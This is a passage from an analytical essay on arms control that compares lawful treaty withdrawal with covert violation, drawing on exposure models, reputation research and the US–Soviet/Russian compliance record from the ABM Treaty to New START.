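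Suppose the partner needs 12 months to respond, the treaty requires 6 months' notice, and a violation takes 60 months to discover. An exit then leaves the partner exposed for 6 months and a breach for 72. The risk from each act is its months of exposure multiplied by its probability, so an exit would have to be 12 times as likely as a breach to pose the same risk.

The table changes one number at a time. Its last column assumes the partner thinks an exit is six times as likely as a breach, for instance 30 percent versus 5 percent.

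| Change from the starting case | Exposure after exit (months) | Exposure after breach (months) | How many times likelier exit must be to do equal harm | Greater risk if exit is six times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 72 | 12 | Breach |
| Notice of 12 months | 0 | 72 | No number is enough | Breach |
| Notice of 3 months | 9 | 72 | 8 | Breach |
| No notice | 12 | 72 | 6 | Equal |
| Detection lag of 24 months | 6 | 36 | 6 | Equal |
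| Detection lag of 6 months | 6 | 18 | 3 | Exit |
| Response time of 6 months | 0 | 66 | No number is enough | Breach |
| Response time of 36 months | 30 | 96 | 3.2 | Exit |

In this model, a single exit never does more harm than a single breach, because any notice of an exit shortens the partner's exposure and any delay in detecting a breach lengthens it. Exit is the greater risk only when it is sufficiently more likely than breach. That threshold is lower when the partner would detect a violation quickly or would need a long time to respond to either event.

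Long response times matter most for the kind of weapons that the ABM Treaty covered. If the partner needs ten years to respond and the other numbers stay the same, an exit exposes it for 114 months and a breach for 180. An exit then has to be only 1.6 times as likely as a breach to do the same expected harm.

The starting lag of 60 months is roughly what the history of the 9M729 suggests, and the 24-month row uses a lag close to that for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

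The model may understate the harm from a breach because it assumes that the partner begins to respond as soon as it detects a violation. Governments may first spend years arguing about the facts. Moscow took almost six years to admit that the radar was illegal. If a dispute delays the response by 60 months, the exposure from a breach rises from 72 months to 132, and an exit has to be 22 times as likely as a breach to do equal harm. The partner can shorten this delay by preparing during the dispute.

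The model also assumes that a state has its forbidden weapon on the day it stops complying, but in practice the state has to build one. The United States installed its first new interceptor in 2004, two years after leaving the ABM Treaty. If building takes 24 months, the exposure in the starting case falls to zero after an exit but only to 48 months after a breach. A state that secretly prepared before leaving can't claim this reduction, because its partner may face a finished weapon soon after the notice period ends.

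### What the months leave out

The model's largest omission is the permanent loss of the treaty's restraint after an exit. The model includes harm only until the partner has restored its position, but the partner may have preferred that neither side need the weapons. Suppose the treaty would otherwise have lasted ten more years, and the partner considers each month without it a tenth as bad as a month of exposure. That adds the equivalent of 12 months of exposure to the harm from an exit, for a total of 18. Exits then have to be only four times as likely as breaches for the expected harm to be equal. If the partner considers each lost month half as bad as a month of exposure, the total is 66 months, and the two acts are almost equally harmful.

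A breach, like a withdrawal, can end a treaty. The INF Treaty ended largely because Russia violated it, so Russia is responsible for much of the lost restraint. The Soviet Union eventually demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar, which had violated the ABM Treaty, and that treaty remained in force.

The radar case also points to a second omission. A state that cheats but stays in a treaty is still bound by it and may still have to accept inspections, so its partners can cite a specific rule and demand that it comply again. Peh and Park argue that the inspectors' evidence against North Korea helped make possible the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with Washington on the North's nuclear programme. According to Roberts, the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with an important part in persuading North Korea's leaders. Partners have less leverage after a lawful exit, because they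 can't demand that a state return to limits that no longer bind it.

This advantage is easy to exaggerate. North Korea left the NPT anyway, and members of a large treaty may not care about a distant violation. Roberts observed that the NPT's Middle Eastern members showed little interest in restoring North Korean compliance, while East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's violations.

Counting months also treats a violation as a gap in protection and ignores what it suggests about a state's plans. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that breaking a security agreement marks a state as dangerous as well as unreliable. Other states have already accepted the arming that a state's commitments allow, but arming in breach of them crosses a line everybody can recognise, which makes it easier for worried governments to respond together.

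This argument implies that a missile should cause more alarm if a state builds it in secret violation of a treaty than if the state withdraws first. That seems right about the state's honesty but less clearly right about the danger, because a state that withdraws is no longer bound by any of the treaty's limits, and its neighbours face the same missile either way.

### Do the records show character or opportunity?

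The United States left the ABM and INF treaties openly, while Moscow broke the first in secret and very probably the second. This difference might come from opportunity rather than from one government being more honest than the other. In an open society, legislators who control the budget, reporters, and employees who may talk can all expose a secret weapons programme. A government that can't keep such a secret has to leave the treaty if it wants the weapon, while a closed government can stay in and cheat.

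In a made-up example, two equally unscrupulous governments would each gain 10 points by escaping a treaty limit. A government that leaves openly loses 7 points through reduced cooperation, for a net gain of 3. A government caught cheating loses 20.

In the open society the chance of exposure is 80 percent, so cheating has an expected loss of 16 and a net result of minus 6, and the government leaves the treaty instead. In the closed society the chance is only 20 percent, so cheating has an expected loss of 4 and a net gain of 6, and the government cheats. The two governments have the same character but very different records.

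Character can still matter. If the closed government disliked lying enough to subtract 5 points for it, cheating would bring it only 1 point and it would leave too. An unscrupulous government would also leave if the chance of exposure rose above 35 percent, or if the penalty rose above 35 points, which is Iklé's argument about consequences. In each case the government switches from cheating to leaving, not to complying, so better verification may produce more exits.

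Game theory gives the opportunity reading some support. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) studies costly signals, gestures that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to make. It finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

Giving notice of withdrawal puts a state at a disadvantage, much as a cooperative gesture would, because it warns the partner and frees it to respond. A deceitful state that could cheat safely would rather avoid that disadvantage. Notice is therefore good evidence of honesty only if the state could have cheated in secret instead. In the earlier example, an exit raised the chance that a state was scrupulous to 83 percent because deceitful states rarely left. If a society is so open that even a deceitful government would leave half the time, the chance stays at 50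 percent after an exit.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, and the results supported the direction of the signalling effects it predicts. They noted that little empirical work exists on how states reassure each other. The experiments concerned cooperation rather than withdrawal, so they support the logic of costly signals but not its application to treaty withdrawal.

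The history of arms control shows that the opportunities did differ. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, written in the 1980s, describes a long quarrel over inspection. The United States wanted assurance that it could check an agreement before it disarmed, while the Soviet Union wanted agreement on disarmament first and regarded inspection without it as spying. In the record SIPRI examined, 20 of 22 American proposals on verification included intrusive measures, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones.

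Moscow's secrecy did not prove that it planned to cheat. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. SIPRI points out that the US Air Force then lacked accurate information about Soviet targets. The flights would have supplied it, so the Soviet Union, as the weaker country, had an honest reason to refuse.

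The American demand for inspection was not always proof of good faith either. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator in the talks that produced the ABM Treaty, wrote that President Nixon had told the negotiating team to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. The United States also had secrets to protect. William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels in its secret workshops. Open societies can hide some weapons programmes, at least for a while, so their opportunity to conceal a breach differs from that of closed societies only in degree.

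According to the United States, Russia began secret work on the missile that violated the INF Treaty within a few years after inspections ended. This timing is consistent with the view that Russia violated the treaty because the end of inspections gave it the opportunity. But Russia also had new reasons to want the missile by then, so the timing does not prove that inspections had deterred it earlier.

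*Disaggregating Noncompliance* (Fuhrmann and Berejikian, 2012) comes closest to a statistical test. It examines whether each country with an active nuclear weapons programme between 1968 and 2004 pursued the bomb inside the NPT, which meant cheating, or outside it. Governments whose leaders faced stronger domestic constraints were less likely to cheat. Having to win elections did not seem to make a difference.

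This result suggests that institutions matter, but it does not show how. Fuhrmann and Berejikian argue that other domestic actors can restrain a leader. A different explanation is that secrets leak. The two are hard to separate, because a leader who needs the consent of more people also has to tell more people. The study also compares cheating with never joining, so it provides little evidence about states that join and later leave.

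Other research suggests that democracies have reasons to leave that are unrelated to their ability to cheat. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) used data on 493 organisations from 1945 to 2014. It found that states were more likely to leave organisations that could outvote them or that had given power to independent officials, and that the effect was stronger for democracies. The paper's explanation is that voters punish elected governments for unpopular decisions made abroad.

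Britain left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in 1985 after failing to change how UNESCO raised and spent money, a problem that a secret violation would not have solved. This reason for leaving may not apply directly to arms treaties, which rarely let other members outvote a state. But Britain's exit weakens the claim that open societies leave agreements only because they can't cheat.

Some closed governments have also left agreements openly. Russia renounced START II, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, though only after others had found evidence that it was cheating. Whether autocracies generally comply less than democracies is still uncertain. Schmid, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, notes that nobody had studied the question systematically, and begins to do so through an experiment with 2,000 senior officials in ten countries.

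Opportunity alone is least able to explain what Moscow did after others had found the Krasnoyarsk radar. It kept up its denial for years when it had little secrecy left to protect, then admitted the truth while Soviet military programmes were still far more secret than American ones. Opportunity can help explain why the Soviet Union started building the radar, but the denial and the admission depended more on who was in charge and what they wanted from Washington.

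Opportunity therefore probably explains much of the difference between the two records, but not all of it. A discovered violation is still evidence against a state's reliability, even if another government would have done the same in its place. Guzman's model supports this. In the model, cheating does not further damage the reputation of a state that everyone expected to cheat, but that is because nobody trusted the state already.

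The distinction matters most when a new agreement changes what a state can hide. If a closed state cheated mainly because it could, strong inspections should make it more likely to comply or to leave openly. If it cheated because its leaders think little of their promises, they will look for ways to cheat that inspectors can't detect. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* suggests starting with a series of small agreements that let each side test the other without risking much. These tests are informative only if the state has something to gain by cheating and its partner has a good chance of catching it.

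A state's record of leaving treaties openly is also harder to apply to a new kind of agreement. That record comes from treaties on missiles and radars, which are large and take many people to build. It is much weaker evidence of how the state would behave under a treaty covering something a few people could do unnoticed.

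## Do other governments hold exits and violations against a state?

Researchers have measured how governments, officials and ordinary people react when a state leaves or breaks a treaty. These reactions may be wrong as predictions, since a government may shun a state that would have kept its next promise or forgive one that is about to break it. They still matter because they are among the consequences a state faces for leaving or cheating.

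### What lawful exits have cost

*Damaged Relations*, Schmidt's article in the American Journal of Political Science, provides the best evidence on exits. It uses records of 2,579 multilateral treaties from the UN's public register, covering 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew from them 1,430 times. In 572 cases, one state left while the others stayed bound. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases that were the first such exit from a treaty, because one exit can prompt others and make the results harder to interpret.

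The notice matched the treaty's withdrawal clause, at least on timing, in all but two of these 222 exits.

Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties another state ratified each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's score towards the United States was four.

A fall in this number after an exit would not prove much by itself, because states might be ratifying fewer treaties in general. Schmidt therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among states outside it. He illustrates the method with seven states, A to G, and three treaties. State C belongs to all three treaties and then leaves Treaty 1. A and B are the other members of Treaty 1, and D, E, F and G share only other treaties with C.

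| Group | Ratifications of C's treaties before the exit | After the exit | Change per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Treaty 1 (A, B) | 3, or 1.5 per state | 1, or 0.5 per state | −1 |
| Non-members (D, E, F, G) | 4, or 1 per state | 2, or 0.5 per state | −0.5 |

Both groups became less active, but the members' average fell by 0.5 more. This difference is the estimated effect of the exit, equivalent to one fewer treaty joined for every two members.

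With the real data, Schmidt matched each treaty member to non-members that had resembled it in the four years before the exit. He matched them on how often they had joined treaties with the departing state, how much they traded with it, and how democratic and powerful they were.

Over the seven years after an exit, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the leaver, relative to the matched non-members. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and reached 9.8 percent after four years. An average treaty had about 25 members, each joining about 2.1 of the leaver's treaties a year, so they would normally have ratified 368 over seven years. The estimated reduction lowers that to 339, which is a modest penalty.

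Schmidt tested whether relations had already worsened before the exit by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. He found no significant fall in cooperation before the real date. He also checked whether the states that left had turned away from their former partners. They joined fewer treaties after leaving, but they did not avoid former partners more than other states.

### Damaged relations or a bad reputation?

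Non-members did not change their behaviour after an exit. Withdrawals are public, so if leaving a treaty gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, non-members should have become more cautious too. In a summary for the journal's website, Schmidt argues instead that states learn from direct experience. The remaining members lose a commitment the leaver had made to them and suffer the consequences, so the exit damages their relations with that state in particular.

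In his examples from the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal, the other parties said they were disappointed that the United States had not met its obligations. But Japan, which was not a party, did not criticise the United States and said only that a major effect on the deal would be discouraging. Australia's prime minister expressed regret but noted that Trump had promised "for a long time" to leave. That remark fits Guzman's model, in which observers learn little from an act they expected.

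Members penalised a state more for prominent exits, meaning those by a major power, from a treaty with at least 20 members, or from an international organisation's founding charter. Exits from security and economic treaties reduced later cooperation on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on later security and economic cooperation.

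Schmidt also closely studied an exit from a security agreement, France's 1966 withdrawal from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations. But when Charles de Gaulle told the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops must leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials then sought greater concessions from France as punishment.

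Countries outside NATO reacted differently. The Japan Times covered the crisis heavily that March and April but reported no statement on it by a Japanese official. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. NATO members ratified fewer agreements with France starting in 1966, but the number had recovered by 1972.

Schmidt's case against a general reputation is weakened because ratifications are an imprecise measure of trust. A government may join a convention because of its many other members, even if it trusts one of them less. Non-members could therefore have thought worse of the state that left without declining to join any treaties. However, ratifications are just as imprecise a measure of the members' trust, and the members' behaviour did change.

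The study also has large gaps on treaties like the ABM and INF treaties. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt left out bilateral treaties because the UN's records often do not show which side ended them, and either side could be responsible for a later fall in cooperation. The data also exclude hidden violations, so the study can estimate how much a lawful exit reduces later cooperation, but not whether a violation would have reduced it more.

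### Wider damage from leaving organisations

Some research suggests that the damage spreads beyond former partners. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that leaving an international organisation is associated with worse political risk ratings, lower investor confidence, a lower chance of winning an elected seat on the UN Security Council, and fewer new treaties with other states. Material losses were limited on average, at least for economic organisations.

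Investors are not members of the organisations that states leave, so their reaction looks more like a judgment about reputation than a response to a damaged relationship. This is in tension with Schmidt's finding about non-members. The difference may be partly because people notice an exit from an organisation more than an exit from an ordinary treaty, as Schmidt's results on founding charters suggest.

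Investors and governments may instead be reacting to whatever led the state to leave. The policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that states are more likely to leave when their power is declining or their policies have drifted from those of other members. Either could worry an investor even if the state stayed.

The brief also counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, and the state later returned in about half of them. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO twice, and has announced a third departure for the end of 2026.

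The same research comes fairly close to comparing exits with violations. Its full data set has 488 departures, about a fifth of them suspensions, which organisations sometimes impose on members that break key commitments. The two authors say their book reaches many similar conclusions about suspensions. But a suspension is already a punishment, and those in the brief's examples followed a coup or the invasion of Ukraine, which nobody could have kept secret. Suspensions are therefore a poor guide to how governments treat a state caught hiding a missile.

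### Judging a state that broke its word

Most of the evidence on violations comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of an invented story. This avoids the problem that real violators hide their conduct. But respondents lose nothing by giving a harsh answer, whereas governments that punish a violator often harm their own interests.

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) describes matching surveys in the United States and South Korea. Americans read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with their country and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. One group read that an independent monitor had found South Korea violating the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces. The other group read that South Korea had complied. Both groups then judged whether South Korea would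 keep a new agreement to protect historical artefacts during war. South Koreans read the same story and judged how far Americans would trust their country.

Americans who read about the violation thought South Korea was less likely to comply with future agreements on similar subjects. The less an agreement had to do with prisoners of war, the weaker their doubts were. South Koreans expected the damage to their country's reputation to extend to more subjects than it did. If leaders share this fear, it may discourage them from cheating more than foreigners' actual reactions would justify.

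This suggests that a violation of a missile treaty would count against a state most in another weapons treaty and less in an agreement on trade or fishing. But the experiment compared a violation only with compliance, so no group read that South Korea had given notice and left. The story also concerned an ally and presented the monitor's finding as settled, whereas real violators usually dispute such findings.

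### What denials and excuses achieve

Governments accused of a violation often deny it, as Russia did over the 9M729. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested whether such denials work. In September 2024 they surveyed about 2,800 Americans, who each read two stories set five years in the future. In one, a foreign country's troops had reportedly invaded a neighbour. In the other, a government had reportedly imprisoned members of opposition groups.

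Respondents then read one of four replies from the accused government. In the invasion story, the government declined to comment, blamed separatists for the attack, called the rules on using force obsolete, or admitted the attack but said it was defending itself against countries that harboured terrorists. Respondents rated their support for punishments such as public condemnation and economic sanctions, and Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into one scale.

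A denial reduced willingness to punish by 0.16 on this scale compared with silence, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The excuse of special circumstances reduced it by 0.28, and calling the rules obsolete had no clear effect. Denials worked by making people less certain that the government was guilty, while excuses made them less outraged.

In each story, the country was also randomly given a history of either following or violating international law. The effect of the excuse was about 50 percent larger than that of this record, which puts the record's effect at roughly 0.19. If the effects add up, a government with a bad record could make up most of the difference by denying the charge.

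Some respondents also read a reply from a UN expert body. When it cited physical evidence and eyewitnesses, it completely cancelled the effect of a denial. It recovered only about 0.1 of the 0.28 lost to the excuse.

Morse and Pratt repeated the survey with 285 foreign policy and defence officials from several countries, more than half of them American. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the first results were due to public ignorance. Excuses seemed to work mainly on officials from richer countries such as the United States and Britain, and denials mainly on officials from countries such as India and Nigeria, but the groups were too small to establish this difference.

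Denials may work better in arms control than in this experiment, because often no neutral body has evidence to rebut them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the IAEA, but the INF Treaty had no such body. A hidden missile also harms no one until someone fires it, so it would probably cause less outrage than an invasion.

A government that makes this excuse, like one that invokes a supreme-interests clause, says that a threat justifies an exception to its normal commitments. If the argument helps a government that has broken the law, it may help one that is leaving a treaty lawfully at least as much, though Morse and Pratt did not test this.

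Accused governments can also limit their loss of support at home. In *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) surveyed Americans about violations of the rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. A government could recover some support by reaffirming its commitment to the rules, shifting the blame or attacking the treaty, but none of these fully repaired its image. The three responses appealed to different voters, so a government can choose the one that suits its supporters.

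A state that leaves a treaty openly can give excuses but cannot deny that it left, so a lawful exit may draw a stronger reaction than suspected cheating, even from partners who consider cheating far worse. Suppose a state's partners would cut cooperation by 20 percent if they were certain it had cheated. If they think an accusation is only 35 percent likely to be true and react in proportion, they will cut cooperation by 7 percent, slightly less than the 7.9 percent Schmidt found after lawful exits. A mild reaction to a suspected violation is therefore poor evidence that other governments regard it as a minor offence.

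### Broken promises of peace

Other experiments concern assurances, a state's promises not to act aggressively. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked Americans about a dispute between China and Japan over a group of islands. Those who read that China had broken earlier commitments rated its assurances about 0.3 points less credible on a five-point scale. But in that version China had also behaved more aggressively in the past, so the broken commitments may not explain the whole difference.

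A later experiment, with 1,515 American adults in May 2024, separated the two. Each participant read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peaceful development (China) or military restraint (Japan). This lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91.

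The build-up was the same in both versions, so the broken promise itself caused some of the damage. This supports Blandford's argument that arming in breach of a commitment alarms others more than arming alone. But respondents who read about the broken promise were not clearly less willing to work with the Chinese or Japanese government.

Americans were more forgiving of Japan, an ally, than of China, a rival, which also makes real reactions hard to compare. NATO governments responded mildly to the US exit from the ABM Treaty and firmly to the Russian missile, but the first case involved an ally and the second a rival. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference in their responses was due to the conduct itself.

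Even a flagrant violation can divide opinion. *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation* (Walter, 2026) studied reactions to seven real disputes, including support for sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Walter's argument applied only to people who saw the other state's behaviour as uncooperative and who disliked both the drawbacks of a tough response and the risk that a soft one would encourage others. More than 90 percent of respondents in Finland and Sweden met these conditions, compared with 40 percent in Hungary.

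Walter found that people were generally less willing to compromise when told that it could encourage others than when told about the drawbacks of being tough. A government may therefore go easy on a violator to avoid the drawbacks of punishing it, while still expecting it to cheat again. Her study covers violations, threats and attempts to keep only the attractive parts of an agreement, but it does not test reactions to an exit itself.

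### The missing comparison

None of these studies had people judge both a lawful exit and a covert violation of the same treaty. A short search turned up no study that did, though one may exist.

Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* describes experiments in the United States and Argentina on leaving the Paris climate agreement. Public support for the agreement weakened when there were signs that a government would withdraw, especially among the leader's supporters. But these experiments measured support for the agreement rather than trust in the state leaving it.

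*Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* found that participants were more willing to break a private contract when it stated the damages they would owe. This fits Brewster's argument that a fixed price can make non-performance seem more acceptable. However, participants were deciding about their own conduct, and the other party to a contract may view a breach differently.

The existing numbers cannot settle which act costs a state more. Schmidt's 7.9 percent refers to ratifications by governments over seven years, while Morse and Pratt's 0.16 refers to answers on a punishment scale. A direct test would give people the same treaty, the same weapon and the same date on which the weapon entered service, and change only how the state got there. Different groups would read that the state:

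- joined the treaty and complied;
- never joined, and built the missile;
- joined, left with six months' notice, and then built the missile;
- built the missile secretly while a member, and admitted it when caught;
- built it secretly while a member, and denied it when caught.

Respondents would then rate separately how likely the state was to stay in a new agreement, comply while it was a party, and give warning before it stopped complying. They would also say whether their country should sign and what inspections it should demand. If they gave the state that withdrew low ratings only for staying in, that would support Helfer's view that lawful exit does little harm to a state's reputation for obeying the law. Comparing these ratings with those from the group that read about a state that never joined would test his conjecture that a rare exit does about as much damage as declining to ratify.

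The story should also vary whether the state is an ally or a rival, and whether the respondent's own country belonged to the treaty. Varying the respondent's country's membership would test Schmidt's claim that direct experience matters more than general reputation.

Detecting a difference as small as the effect of a denial in Morse and Pratt's survey would take about 390 people per group, or about 1,950 for the five versions. Describing the state as an ally to half the respondents and a rival to the other half would double that. Officials would be much harder to recruit. Morse and Pratt contacted about 22,000 people to get 285 usable responses. At that rate, comparing just two versions among officials would require contacting about 60,000 of them.

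Researchers could also apply Schmidt's method to violations, starting from the date a treaty's own inspectors publicly reported one. This would measure what governments did rather than what people said they would do. It would cover only violations that inspectors found, and arms control may have too few of those for a reliable estimate.

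## How well does a past record predict what a state does next?

Surveys measure reactions to hypothetical treaty partners, but the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have a treaty record of more than fifty years. That is long enough to check whether a state that left a treaty or cheated on one went on to do the same again.

The table covers the main arms control agreements that both states have made since 1972. An entry is "admitted" if neither side disputes it, because the state acknowledges what it did or its rival accepts that it complied. It is "alleged" if the accused state denies the facts, and "contested" if the two sides broadly agree on the facts but not on whether the conduct broke the agreement.

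| Agreement | On-site inspection | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement on long-range missiles, 1972–77 | None | Kept the limits (admitted) | Kept the main limits (admitted) |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | None | New radars in Greenland and England (contested); left in 2002 (admitted) | Radar near Krasnoyarsk (admitted) |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | None | Secret defensive research (contested); weapons work in foreign laboratories (alleged) | Soviet weapons programme (admitted); Russian programme today (alleged) |
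| SALT II, signed 1979, never in force | None | Openly exceeded the limits in 1986 (admitted) | New missile type, coded test data (contested) |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, since 1990 | For larger nuclear tests | No tests since 1992 (admitted) | Small tests without notice since 1996 (alleged) |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | Until 2001 | Launchers, target missiles and drones (contested); suspended and left in 2019 (admitted) | 9M729 missile (alleged, very probable); suspended in 2019 (admitted) |
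| Treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE), since 1992 | Yes, but not in Russia after 2007 | Stopped sharing data with Russia in 2011, suspended in 2023 (admitted) | Troops in Georgia and Moldova (contested); suspended in 2007, left in 2023 (admitted) |
| START, 1994–2009 | Yes | Met the limits (admitted); inspection details (contested) | Met the limits (admitted); inspection details (contested) |
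| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | At declared sites | Destroyed its stockpile by 2023, eleven years late (admitted) | Destroyed its declared stockpile by 2017, five years late (admitted); later use of chemical weapons (alleged) |
| Open Skies Treaty, since 2002 | Observation flights | Limits on Russian flights (contested); left in 2020 (admitted) | Limits on flights over Kaliningrad (contested); left in 2021 (admitted) |
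| Moscow Treaty, 2003–11 | None of its own | Complied (admitted) | Complied (admitted) |
| New START, 2011–26 | Until 2020 | Met the limits (admitted); converted launchers, withheld data from 2023 (contested) | Met the limits in 2018 (admitted); suspended in 2023 (admitted) |

Much of this evidence comes from the parties themselves. In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. State Department concludes that its own country met all its obligations in 2024. The report does distinguish "violations", which the U.S. government considers established, from "compliance concerns", where the facts or the law remain uncertain.

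Russia's accusations deserve at least as much caution. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) covers Russian complaints about US patents and about the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Georgia that the United States helped fund. In November 2022, only Russia and China voted for a UN Security Council investigation of similar claims about laboratories in Ukraine.

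In 2001, the press revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. US officials called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The gravest admitted breach in the table is the Soviet biological weapons programme. When the Soviet Union became a party to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, and to destroy any it had or turn them to peaceful use. The convention had no inspectors, and Moscow expanded its programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

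In January 1984, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, in a report to Congress that also covered the Krasnoyarsk radar. In April 1992, 17 years after the Soviet Union joined the convention, President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed.

Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted one of the two breaches and hid the other. In October 1989 it acknowledged that the radar, which satellites could photograph, was illegal. That same month a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected and told Britain about the germ programme, which satellites could not photograph. When American and British officials raised the programme in 1990, the same government denied it.

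Yeltsin's admission did not settle the matter either. According to the State Department, Russia's later declarations have been incomplete and misleading, Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme, and key military sites remain closed. The department concludes that Russia absorbed the programme rather than dismantling it and still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The public evidence is largely Russia's secrecy and construction at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. The new buildings could also serve defensive research, but the secrecy is hard to excuse in a state that has admitted to inheriting an illegal programme.

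### States that both leave and cheat

Russia has both left treaties and cheated on them, which makes its record harder to use for prediction. It left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, a year after the United States. In 2023 it left the CFE treaty, which limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other conventional weapons in Europe, after giving five months' notice. It had already suspended that treaty in 2007, although the text had no provision for suspension.

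Russia has both cheated and withdrawn openly, but there is less evidence that the United States has done both. The United States has left three of these treaties and openly abandoned the limits of a fourth, SALT II. It has not admitted to secretly breaking any of them, and no accusation against it is as well supported as the one against Russia over the 9M729 missile. An observer who expected Washington to leave openly would have been right so far, but one who expected Moscow only to cheat would have missed its open withdrawals in 2021 and 2023.

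Russia's choice between covert violation and lawful withdrawal probably depended partly on what it could hide. It could hide germ laboratories but not tank armies, which by 2023 it was using in a full-scale war in Ukraine.

### Limits that both states kept

Both states also kept important agreements after breaking or leaving others. START, which came into force in 1994, limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads, counted under the treaty's rules. Both met that limit by the 2001 deadline and stayed within it until the treaty expired in 2009, although they argued about inspection details throughout. By the time it expired, Moscow had admitted to the radar and the germ programme, and Washington had left the ABM Treaty.

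New START followed in 2011, and the United States and Russia finished its reductions in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* notes that each side confirmed the other's compliance that year, and that a US report in 2020 still found both in full compliance. The United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties while New START was in force but never left New START.

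Russia's conduct in these years is the best evidence against judging a state as if its character were fixed. On the American account, Russia continued testing the 9M729 and then fielded it, in violation of the INF Treaty, while reducing its long-range forces to meet New START's limits. New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, whereas inspections under the INF Treaty had ended.

Russia's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a comparison of its conduct with and without inspection. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, with inspectors watching. A few months later, Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, report a US finding that Russia had failed to uphold the convention. Russia denies using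 such weapons. If the accusations are true, Russia cheated where there were no inspectors, even though it had complied under inspection.

Russia's admitted and probable secret breaches involve limits that were not subject to inspection. What outsiders can see does not alone explain this pattern, because inspections make cheating easier to find. If Russia had cheated equally everywhere, most of the known cases should involve inspected limits.

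But inspections may not fully explain this compliance, because states are more willing to accept inspectors where they already mean to comply. Russia's chemical stockpile was old and costly to guard, and other countries helped pay to destroy it. New START gave Russia the same limits as a richer rival. The inspections may have been a sign that Moscow valued these agreements as well as a reason it kept them.

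American compliance depends less clearly on inspection. As far as anyone knows, the United States kept the ABM Treaty's limits for thirty years without on-site inspections. The United States and Russia also kept the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections, although inspections under START continued until 2009.

Verification therefore looks like a better guide than character to whether Russia will comply with a particular limit, though it is a poor guide to whether Russia or the United States will stay in a treaty. The United States left Open Skies, a treaty designed entirely for observation, and Russia refused to resume New START inspections and then suspended the treaty.

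### One state, several reputations

To explain such uneven records, Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state has several reputations. In their account, a breach should change other states' expectations only about agreements that could become more burdensome for the same reasons and agreements that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

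Suppose one treaty is worth 10 points to a state and another is worth 3. The burden of complying with each is usually 1 point, so the state keeps both. If the burden of each rises to 5, the state breaks the less valuable treaty and keeps the other. If it rises to 12, the state breaks both. A breach of the more valuable treaty is therefore a reason to worry about the lesser one, but a breach of the lesser treaty is only weak evidence about the more valuable one. If the burden rises for only one treaty, even the more valuable one, a breach of it is weak evidence about the other.

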